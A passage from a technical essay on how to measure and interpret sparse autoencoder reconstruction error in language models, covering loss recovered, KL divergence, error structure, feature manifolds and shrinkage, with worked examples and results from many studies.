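The percentages are high because the baseline is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero leaves the later layers with no information about the text. Uniform guessing over a 50,000-token vocabulary would give a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, and the zeroed model in this example does worse than that. Almost any reconstruction that keeps some information about the text will therefore recover most of the gap in loss between the zeroed model and the original.

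The baseline is much closer to the original loss for a single MLP block. If zeroing one block raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, a spliced loss of 3.3 gives a loss recovered of −50%. The delta loss is 0.3 in both cases, so differences in loss recovered between SAEs at different sites mostly reflect differences in the baselines.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) showed that the same reconstructions can look much better on one measure than on another. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens and a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Its reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss. However, a language model could match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstructions put in using only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The researchers consider this compute comparison the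 more natural measure.

Converting the rise in loss into an equivalent cut in compute is also biased, but towards making reconstructions look worse. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The conversion also requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few people outside the large laboratories have. But it shows whether the remaining loss is large by the standards of language modelling, which the 98.2% figure does not.

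Scores close to 100% also make real differences look small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for SAEs with about 64,000 features on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. A hundredfold increase in training data raised the loss recovered by half a percentage point, from 98.4% to 98.9%, with about 86 features active per token in both cases. But the share of the loss not recovered fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, so the delta loss fell by about a third.

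Mendoza-Smith's main result needs a similar conversion. His SAEs save storage by allowing each feature direction only a few nonzero coordinates. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version has 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a standard SAE. Its loss recovered is 84% of the standard SAE's, and therefore at most about 84%. For the model in the table above, that would mean a delta loss of at least 1.44, enough to quadruple the perplexity. A reader could easily mistake 84% for a mild loss of quality, though the storage savings may still justify it for some purposes.

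*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Gemma Scope dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and checked them on Wikipedia articles and on a mixture of general text and chat logs. Loss recovered, averaged over all 42 layers, was high on both. The paper takes this as confirmation that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour at every layer. An average can't confirm that for each layer, and loss recovered can be high even when a good deal of information is missing. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan measured two Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 6. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 active features per token, and the other left 19% with about 76.

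### Same loss, different predictions

Delta loss avoids the problem of the baseline, but it looks at only one probability per position. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and just before the last word the model assigns these probabilities:

| Next token | Original | Spliced |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The loss at this position is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 in both runs, so the delta loss is zero, but the model's most probable answer changes from Sydney to Melbourne. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln 6 − 0.1 ln 6, or about 0.90.

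Changes in loss at different positions can also cancel in delta loss. If splicing halves the probability of the correct token at one position and doubles it at another, the loss rises by 0.69 at the first and falls by 0.69 at the second, so the average doesn't change. KL avoids this problem because it is never negative at any position.

The two measures are closely related. Both are averages of ln(p/q), the log of the factor by which a token's probability shrinks. KL weights every possible token by the probability the model originally gave it, while delta loss counts only the tokens that occur in the text. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies, the two averages would be equal over a long enough text. But real models are sometimes confidently wrong, and a reconstruction that blurs a wrong prediction will lower the loss. Delta loss is therefore suitable for checking whether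 the model still predicts text well, but a researcher who wants to explain what this particular model does, including its mistakes, needs KL.

### Which errors matter to the model

MSE and KL can disagree because the later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. For small errors, one can calculate the size of this difference.

Write the reconstruction as a + e, so that e is the error. (The sign doesn't matter here.) To keep things simple, take one token and the prediction made at that token. If e is small, the later layers respond almost linearly, and the logits change by

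δ = Je

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ)

Putting this into the formula for KL gives

KL = ln Σⱼ pⱼ exp(δⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

The next step is to expand the first term in powers of δ. Its first-order part is Σ pᵢδᵢ, which cancels against the second term. What remains, up to second order, is

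KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²]

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance and doesn't change the probabilities. Raising some logits relative to others does change them, and it matters most when those tokens were already likely.

In matrix notation the bracket is δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting δ = Je gives

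KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

For an error of length ℓ along a unit direction u, this is ½ℓ² × uᵀFu, where uᵀFu is the model's sensitivity to the direction u. Replacing F with the identity matrix, which sets the sensitivity to 1 in every direction, gives half the squared error, ½eᵀe.

Take two errors, both of length 0.1, so that each adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. The first lies along a direction with a sensitivity of 100, and the second along one with a sensitivity of 0.01:

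- first error: KL ≈ ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5
- second error: KL ≈ ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

The first error does ten thousand times as much damage as the second. (The approximation is rough at a KL of 0.5, but it isn't off by a factor anywhere near that large.) Training an extractor on MSE penalises the two errors equally, which is why some researchers train on KL as well. Whether SAE errors fall in more damaging directions than random errors of the same length has to be tested experimentally.

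The formula also shows how an SAE can score worse on reconstruction but better on behaviour. The whitened SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B did so because it made smaller errors in directions that mattered to the predictions and larger errors along PC1, where they mattered less.

### Where MSE predicts the damage

Although F varies so much between directions, MSE was still a guide to behaviour in experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active features per token, and found that MSE had a power-law relationship with both KL and delta loss. This means that each halving of the MSE multiplies the damage by the same factor.

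The sensitivity formula may explain this. If a larger dictionary shrinks the error without changing how it is distributed across directions, KL shrinks in proportion to MSE. The relationship depends on that distribution staying the same or changing in a regular way. Gao and colleagues also found two cases in which MSE was misleading.

A TopK SAE trained with k active features can run with a larger number, k′, at test time. The MSE improved for values of k′ slightly above k and then got substantially worse, while downstream loss changed less. The extra features apparently added a lot of error that had little effect on the later layers.

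Gao and colleagues also compared TopK with ReLU and other ways of deciding which features are active. At the same MSE and sparsity, TopK SAEs caused a smaller rise in loss. So a researcher who knows the power law for one kind of SAE can't use it to convert the MSE of another kind into a delta loss.

The relationship between FVU and delta loss also depends on where in the model the SAE is trained. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs in every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models. The FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but residual-stream SAEs consistently had a higher delta loss. Their explanation is that one block's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output is small relative to the whole stream. If the residual stream has a variance of 100 and an MLP block's output has a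 variance of 1, an FVU of 0.2 means a squared error of 20 in the residual stream but only 0.2 in the MLP output, and later layers receive either error through the residual stream.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found the same pattern in SAEs for the later Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The FVU was similar at all three sites, and the delta loss was higher for the residual stream. In the 1B model, wider dictionaries and more active features improved fidelity.

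This pattern does not always hold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs at the same three sites in Qwen3-4B. The attention outputs had high explained variance but did worst on delta loss. The MLP outputs in the middle layers had notably lower explained variance but did less damage when spliced in, so ranking the sites by explained variance would have given the wrong order for behaviour. The paper suggests that the components' different roles in the model may be responsible, but doesn't test this.

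### Qwen-Scope and the first token

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is also a large collection of SAEs. It covers seven Qwen models, with an SAE for every layer and either 50 or 100 active features per token. Its description of the training gives the dictionary widths and the measures taken against features that never fire, but does not report delta loss.

Splicing in reconstructions would be a particularly useful test here because the Qwen Team left very long activations out of the training data. These activations occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. Splicing in reconstructions at every position will therefore put a poor one at the first token, which all later tokens can attend to. The loss may then rise sharply, as it did with the GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on filtered activations. Keeping the first token's original activation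 would avoid much of this increase, but the score would then apply only to a partial splice.

The applications in *Qwen-Scope* don't run into the problem in the same way. To steer a model, the Qwen Team add a multiple of one feature direction d to the original activation h:

h′ = h + αd

A negative α suppresses the feature. In one example, Qwen3 mixed Chinese text into an answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and the Chinese text disappeared. Steering leaves whatever the dictionary fails to capture in h, so the later layers still receive it. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that a direction affects the output, but no evidence that the model could run on the reconstructions alone.

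### What the average leaves out

A delta loss of 0.05 is small if it is spread evenly, because each correct token then loses only about 5% of its probability. But the same average could come from one token in a hundred whose loss rises by 5, while the rest stay the same. At those tokens, the correct token would keep less than 1% of its original probability. This might not matter much for interpretability if the bad tokens were scattered at random, but if they all belonged to one language or one kind of problem, the dictionary would be useless for studying it.

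There is some evidence of the second kind of failure. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss separately on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources. Their SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, whose problems follow fixed formulas, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. If a researcher used these SAEs to study how Gemma handles French or Finnish, the error would be larger than the headline figure.

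Reconstruction error also varies with position in the text. In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose quickly. For MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For attention outputs it kept rising, though very little after the hundredth token, and for the residual stream it levelled off more gradually. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful with a long stretch of preceding text, while MLP blocks do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. Delta loss by position was too noisy for firm conclusions, but it also seemed slightly lower at the start. Tests on short texts will therefore tend to make an SAE look better than tests on longer texts would.

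Reconstructions can be much worse on texts longer than those used in training. Some publicly released SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on texts of 128 tokens, behave as expected up to about that length. At later positions, the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the delta loss all climb steeply, especially in the early layers. One possible reason is that activations at those positions combine positional and contextual information in ways that never occurred in training. But the Pythia-160M dictionary that Delisle and Tan tested did slightly better on the content of long texts.

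Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens throughout, including for GPT-4, and acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Both Gemma Scope reports use 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text, in their main tests. That is much less than a long document or the record of an AI agent's work on a task, so the published figures don't cover the settings where people might most want to monitor a model.

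### Accuracy on tasks

Next-token loss gives every token the same weight, although a user may care about only one of them, such as the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Besides loss recovered, it reports the model's accuracy on benchmarks of questions about images, with reconstructions spliced in at different tokens, and shows that accuracy can suffer badly.

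Replacing the activations of all image tokens with reconstructions reduced accuracy only slightly. When the text tokens were replaced as well, accuracy fell nearly to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. A likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the SAEs were trained mainly on image captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions. The features may have captured the images well but the questions badly. A test on image tokens alone would not have revealed this problem, and a loss measured on captions might not have either.

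### Chat models and refusals

Many of the available SAEs were trained on base models, which have learned only to continue text, but most people want to study the chat models made from them by further training. To test how well the SAEs transfer, Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and spliced in reconstructions from two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and the other on the chat model. The base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did, but they compared less well on FVU.

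Lieberum and colleagues hypothesise that further training mostly changes the strength of features the base model already has, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. This would explain both results, because base-model SAEs would miss the new features, which would raise the FVU but hardly affect the loss.

If that is right, the low delta loss is only partly reassuring. Delta loss is an average over all tokens, so it barely reflects a feature that matters in very few responses, or only at the point that determines whether the model answers. Refusal of harmful requests may depend on such a feature. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 12 to 16 on a large collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well they rebuilt the refusal direction, a direction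 in the residual stream associated with declining harmful requests.

The cosine similarity between the original direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the base-model SAEs and 0.98 for those with the extra training. Even after the best possible rescaling, a cosine of 0.86 leaves 1 − 0.86² = 26% of the squared length unmatched, compared with 4% for a cosine of 0.98, though the paper describes the second cosine as only slightly higher.

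These figures describe only a vector. With 26% of the direction missing, the chat model might refuse just as often, if a rough match is enough for its later layers, or it might comply with some requests it previously refused. Neither the cosine nor the delta loss can show which happens. Finding out would require counting refusals on the same harmful prompts with and without the SAE spliced in.

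## Is the error random, or is something systematic lost?

Splicing shows how much damage an SAE's errors do, but not whether those errors are random or systematic. Random errors make an explanation based on the reconstruction slightly imprecise, but if the SAE consistently drops the same kind of information, the explanation will lack that information even when averaged over more text.

### A random point at the same distance

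Wes Gurnee (2024), posting as wesg on the AI Alignment Forum, compared SAE errors with random ones in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. He used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation, and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation a with reconstruction â, he drew a random point a′ that was just as far away:

‖a′ − a‖ = ‖â − a‖

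The two substitutes have the same squared error, so MSE can't distinguish them. Gurnee spliced in each kind at every token, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random points. They also raised the next-token loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so a handful of very bad tokens can't explain the difference.

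SAEs trained on attention outputs had a much smaller gap, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7, as Gurnee expected for the output of a single layer.

SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, so he then tested whether the lost length does the damage. When he shortened the original activations to the length of their reconstructions but kept their direction, the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the correct length slightly raised their KL, so the harm comes from their direction.

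The other explanation was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens resemble one another and add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To check this, Gurnee replaced only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 texts. All the KL values fell, but at that token the KL from the reconstruction was still more than twice the KL from the random point. The same was true at the next token, except in layer 11.

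The individual results behind these averages vary widely. For each of several tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random points and compared their KL values with the reconstruction's. Many reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random point, and many others had a much higher one. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. He found no link between the gap and how rare a token was, and the gap for the same token varied a lot between contexts.

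In a comment on the post, Logan Riggs reported a partial replication on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. At GPT-2's first attention output, his random perturbations caused a very large KL. He matched the cosine similarity instead of the distance, and thought both results were probably correct. The size of the gap evidently depends on the layer and on how the perturbations are matched.

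### A more realistic baseline

Gurnee suspected that random points might be a bad comparison. He gave the example of a model whose 1,000-dimensional activations vary in only 500 dimensions, while the other 500 barely affect later layers. On average, half of a random error's squared length lies in those other 500 dimensions. None of an SAE's error does, because the activation and the reconstruction both lie in the 500 that vary. For small errors, KL grows with the square of the error's length, so the SAE error would increase KL about twice as much as a random error of the same length, even if its direction within the 500 varying dimensions were completely random. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require later layers to use only about 22% of the dimensions, or 170 of the 768 in GPT-2 small.

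Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the random directions with more realistic ones. They made these by subtracting one activation from another, in two versions:

- **Covariance-matched:** both activations are artificial, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.
- **Real:** both are actual activations from other tokens.

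If an activation is a sum of features plus a fixed offset, subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset and leaves a combination of features. The experiment changes a third activation. Earlier experiments moved an activation towards another one, which partly means removing what was there, and removal does more damage than adding something new.

Lee and Heimersheim first repeated Gurnee's test and confirmed his result. But with the realistic directions, the average KL was generally much closer to that of SAE errors of the same length. At layer 6, the two were nearly the same for SAEs with different numbers of active features. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

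The real version serves as a check on the covariance-matched one. If a few massive activations dominated the covariance, a normal distribution with that covariance would mostly produce differences along PC1. But the two versions gave similar results at layer 6, so this distortion probably doesn't explain the match there.

Covariance may still not capture everything about real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved layer 1 activations in small steps towards various targets and recorded the distance at which the final layer's activations changed most abruptly. This distance averaged about 21 when the target was a real activation and about 26 when it was a random point with matching mean and covariance. However, their directions included a component from subtracting the original activation, and Lee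 and Heimersheim found that without this component, the difference between real and covariance-matched directions almost disappeared.

So "pathological" was too strong a word, because SAE errors are not unusually harmful compared with other directions in which activations vary. But a researcher who sees a small MSE and assumes the error acts like random noise of the same size will underestimate the change in GPT-2's predictions by a factor of two to four and a half.

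This amount of damage is avoidable. Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output probabilities. The KL stayed low along these SAEs' error directions up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

We would expect the match with realistic directions if the error consisted of ordinary features that the SAE had missed or measured badly. But very different errors can have the same average KL, so we have to examine the error itself.

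### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

If missing features were the whole problem, a larger dictionary should keep reducing the error. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to the results. For a dictionary of n features with k active per token, the FVU was approximately

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

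The second term does not contain n. Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss, since adding features leaves it unchanged. With 32 active features, the formula gives these values:

| Features in dictionary | First term | Irreducible term | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Increasing the number of features from 131,000 to 16 million more than halves the first term, but adding still more features would not reduce two thirds of the error that remains. Allowing more features to be active lowers this second term only a little, to 0.18 with 128 active features.

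The term can't be strictly irreducible, because an enormous dictionary could contain a feature pointing towards every possible activation, and a single active feature would then reconstruct each one perfectly. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no such term, but added it because the formula fitted much better with it. The term describes the range of sizes they tested, and it must start to fall at some larger size.

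Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The error fell as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times larger for the GPT-2 small activations and more than 30 million times larger for the Gaussian data, so in practice the error on Gaussian data looks constant.

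### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors directly. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They asked how much of each error one could predict from the activation by a linear rule. Writing e = a − â for the error, they looked for the matrix B that makes Ba as close as possible to e, and split the error accordingly:

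e = Ba + (e − Ba)

Ba is the linear part, and e − Ba is the nonlinear part.

The dictionary in the opening example had no feature along u = (0, 0.8, −0.6), so the error was always u multiplied by the dot product u · a. This is a linear function of a, so B would predict it perfectly. More generally, if an SAE misses a direction at right angles to all its features, the resulting error falls entirely in the linear part.

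Now suppose the SAE in that example can use only one of its two features at a time. When both coefficients are positive, it drops the smaller one, which adds an error of length min(c₁, c₂). No matrix can compute a minimum exactly, so part of this error is nonlinear. A limit on the number of active features can therefore create nonlinear error even when the features are simple directions.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used texts of 1,024 tokens, left out the first 200 positions because they are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and tested each matrix on 97,000 held-out activations. The linear rule explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The share was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features.

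Shrinkage accounts for little of this. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if B had only restored the missing length, Ba would have pointed in the same direction as a. The cosine similarity between Ba and a was only about 0.5.

The length of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length for most SAEs, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Together with the agreement Gurnee found between layers, this is strong evidence that the errors don't fall on tokens at random.

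#### What happens as the dictionary grows

In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance. At other layers the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat, though fewer SAEs were available there. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and predicted that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size.

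They explain this by dividing the error into three components:

error = features not yet learned + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few features, including noise. The introduced error arises when the SAE gives its learned features slightly wrong directions or coefficients. On this account, the linear part consists mainly of the first two components, and the nonlinear part mainly of the third. Larger dictionaries reduce only the first component.

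Engels and colleagues tested the account on data for which they knew the right answer. They treated SAE reconstructions as real activations and ran them through the SAE again with some features hidden. They added noise either to these activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The same procedure failed on activations assembled from random vectors. The interpretation therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the ones an SAE learns, which nobody can check directly.

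Other tests showed smaller differences between the two parts. For one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. These results are consistent with the linear part containing more undiscovered features, but they are weak evidence that the nonlinear part contains none.

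#### Both parts affect the predictions

To test whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the damage to the next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, though perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear part, which stayed constant as dictionaries grew, therefore affects predictions about as much for its size as the linear part, which shrank.

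Engels and colleagues also kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for each token's coefficients. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part is introduced error, most of it must come from the dictionary or the limit on active features rather than from how the encoder chooses coefficients.

### Noise, dense features or curved features?

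Noise is the least worrying explanation, because an extractor should leave noise out. It also fits the slow scaling that Gao and colleagues observed. But noise spread evenly over all directions would have done about as much damage as Gurnee's random points, and SAE errors did several times more. If noise makes up much of the error, it must lie mainly in directions that affect later layers. The error's linear predictability doesn't rule noise out, because B takes the whole activation as input, including any noise.

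At least some of the error has recognisable structure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives which patterns can remain in an SAE's errors once training has reached an optimum. A pattern can remain if it varies widely while the existing features are inactive, but not if it lies along an existing feature's direction and closely follows that feature's activity. In that case, a small change in when the feature fires would improve the result. When SAEs trained on web text processed computer code, their errors did contain patterns of this second kind, so the SAEs had missed structure that would have been useful for code. The clearest cases involved features that responded to whitespace in code, but to formatting or byte-level information in web text.

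Dense features, which are present on a large share of tokens, are a more general problem because they compete for the few active places on almost every token. Gurnee gives the example of position. GPT-2 small encodes a token's position in the text with vectors that span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active features per token to reconstruct position alone. Gao and colleagues found signs of this competition in their GPT-2 small SAEs. The two most frequently active features always tracked position, one growing stronger through the text and the other weaker. They were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and the limit on active features seemed to suppress them on many others.

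This would explain why linear error persists in large dictionaries, because the SAE is limited by how many features can be active at once. But it probably doesn't fully explain the irreducible term. If a few dozen dense dimensions were responsible, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 should have lowered the term much more, but it fell only from 0.20 to 0.18.

The remaining possible explanation is that some concepts don't correspond to single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, and found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, or manifolds. Those for days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's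 output probabilities smoothly, so the shape appears to affect how the model computes its output.

An SAE can represent a curved concept by using a larger dictionary, activating more features at once, or accepting more reconstruction error. For example, suppose the concept is a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one feature at a time to reconstruct each point. It uses the direction nearest the point, and if the angle between them is θ, the smallest possible squared error is sin²θ. The average error is 18% of the variance with four evenly spaced directions, 5% with eight, and 0.6% with 24. If two features can be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

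In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modeled how this might affect a large dictionary. An SAE may reduce its loss more by covering a common curved concept with many narrow features, which they call tiling, than by learning a rare new concept. In their model, the outcome depends on two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i to the power −(1 + α), and the loss on a concept falls as m to the power −β when m features represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, discovered concepts make up a fraction of the dictionary that shrinks toward zero as the SAE grows. In one simulation with a single curved concept, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts.

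Their experiments with artificial data make this outcome seem less likely in practice. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, β was about 0.05 and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features. But when the points also varied in length, as they would if concepts varied in strength, the improvement stopped at about two features per dimension. The SAE had learned a basis, with one feature for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider the second case more realistic. They also searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for the closely packed features that tiling would produce, and found very few. They leave open whether real SAEs waste much of their capacity in this way.

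A value of 0.05 is also close to the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues measured on Gaussian noise. The two experiments used different kinds of SAE, and Michaud and colleagues included a sparsity penalty in the loss, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a very slow decline in error could come from noise or from tiled surfaces, and a researcher can't tell which from the shape of the scaling curve alone.

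Reconstruction error may also fail to reveal that a concept is curved. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its coefficients must preserve the activations' geometry. They found that, in practice, SAEs often spread a curve over a mixture of features, which they call dilution. Some of these features cover a small stretch of the curve, while others respond along much of it. The reconstruction can then be accurate even though no single feature shows that the concept is a curve.

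## How does reconstruction error trade against interpretability?

An SAE can lower its error by using more features per token, but a person then has more features to read. Training has to balance the two. In the common version, the SAE minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

where the second term is the sparsity penalty and λ sets its weight. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active features. But L0 changes in jumps, and training by gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the sum of the coefficients stands in for it. The feature directions also need a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise the SAE could halve every coefficient and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

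Each value of λ produces an SAE with its own L0 and error, so researchers compare designs by training several SAEs of each and plotting their curves of error against L0. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's activations shows the typical shape. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, it gives an FVU of 0.47 with 16 active features, 0.42 with 32, 0.37 with 64 and 0.34 with 128. Over this range, doubling the number of active features a reader must interpret lowers the error by no more than about five percentage points.

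Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used such curves in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to argue for gated SAEs, which were designed to remove a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs to preserve the model's loss equally well. The standard SAEs in this comparison had 50% larger dictionaries, to make up for the extra computation that gated SAEs need in training.

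### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present at strength a, its direction doesn't overlap with any other active feature, and the SAE gives it the coefficient z. The part of the loss that depends on z is

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

The SAE therefore underestimates every active coefficient by λ/2 and drops any feature of strength λ/2 or less. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets a coefficient of 1.8, one of strength 0.5 gets 0.3, and one of strength 0.2 gets 0. This is called *shrinkage*, or feature suppression.

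*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, derives this result and measures the effect in Pythia-70M. The reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers, and almost the full length in the sixth and last. The post then freezes the encoder, so that every feature stays active on the same tokens, and trains other parts of the SAE without the penalty. Rescaling each feature's coefficient and adjusting the offset reduced the MSE by 6% and the perplexity increase from splicing by 16%. Retraining the feature directions as well increased these reductions to 9% and 24%. Part of the error therefore did not depend on which features were active on which tokens.

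The simple derivation predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference to its shrinkage, but the more frequent features needed larger corrections. A reconstruction can also be shorter than the activation without shrinkage. If it points at an angle θ to the activation, the squared error is smallest when its length is cos θ times the activation's length. At 20 degrees that is 94%, even without a penalty. In the first five layers, the repaired SAEs still produced reconstructions of 92% to 98% of the original length, and this effect may explain some of the gap.

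Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute shrinkage to the standard encoder's use of one calculation both to detect whether a feature is active and to estimate its strength. The penalty helps with detection but harms the strength estimate. A gated SAE uses two calculations and applies the penalty only to the one that detects active features. The two calculations share the same directions and differ in scale and offset, so the design adds few parameters.

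With this sharing, a gated encoder is equivalent to one with a *JumpReLU* function, which returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. To filter out noise of up to 0.5, a ReLU encoder has to subtract 0.5 from every value, which turns a true strength of 2 into 1.5. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 filters out the same noise but still returns 2.

JumpReLU SAEs still need a penalty that encourages sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) follows a training method from Anthropic in which the penalty levels off as a coefficient grows, so it barely shrinks large coefficients. TopK SAEs have no such penalty because they limit the number of active features directly. A variant, BatchTopK, applies that limit across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

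In one study, removing shrinkage improved the curve of reconstruction against sparsity without making the features noticeably harder to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge whether 342 features from two language models were interpretable, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, and they were not told which kind of SAE each feature came from, though the blinding was only partial for one group of SAEs. Features from gated SAEs, which remove shrinkage, scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

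### How blended features lower the error

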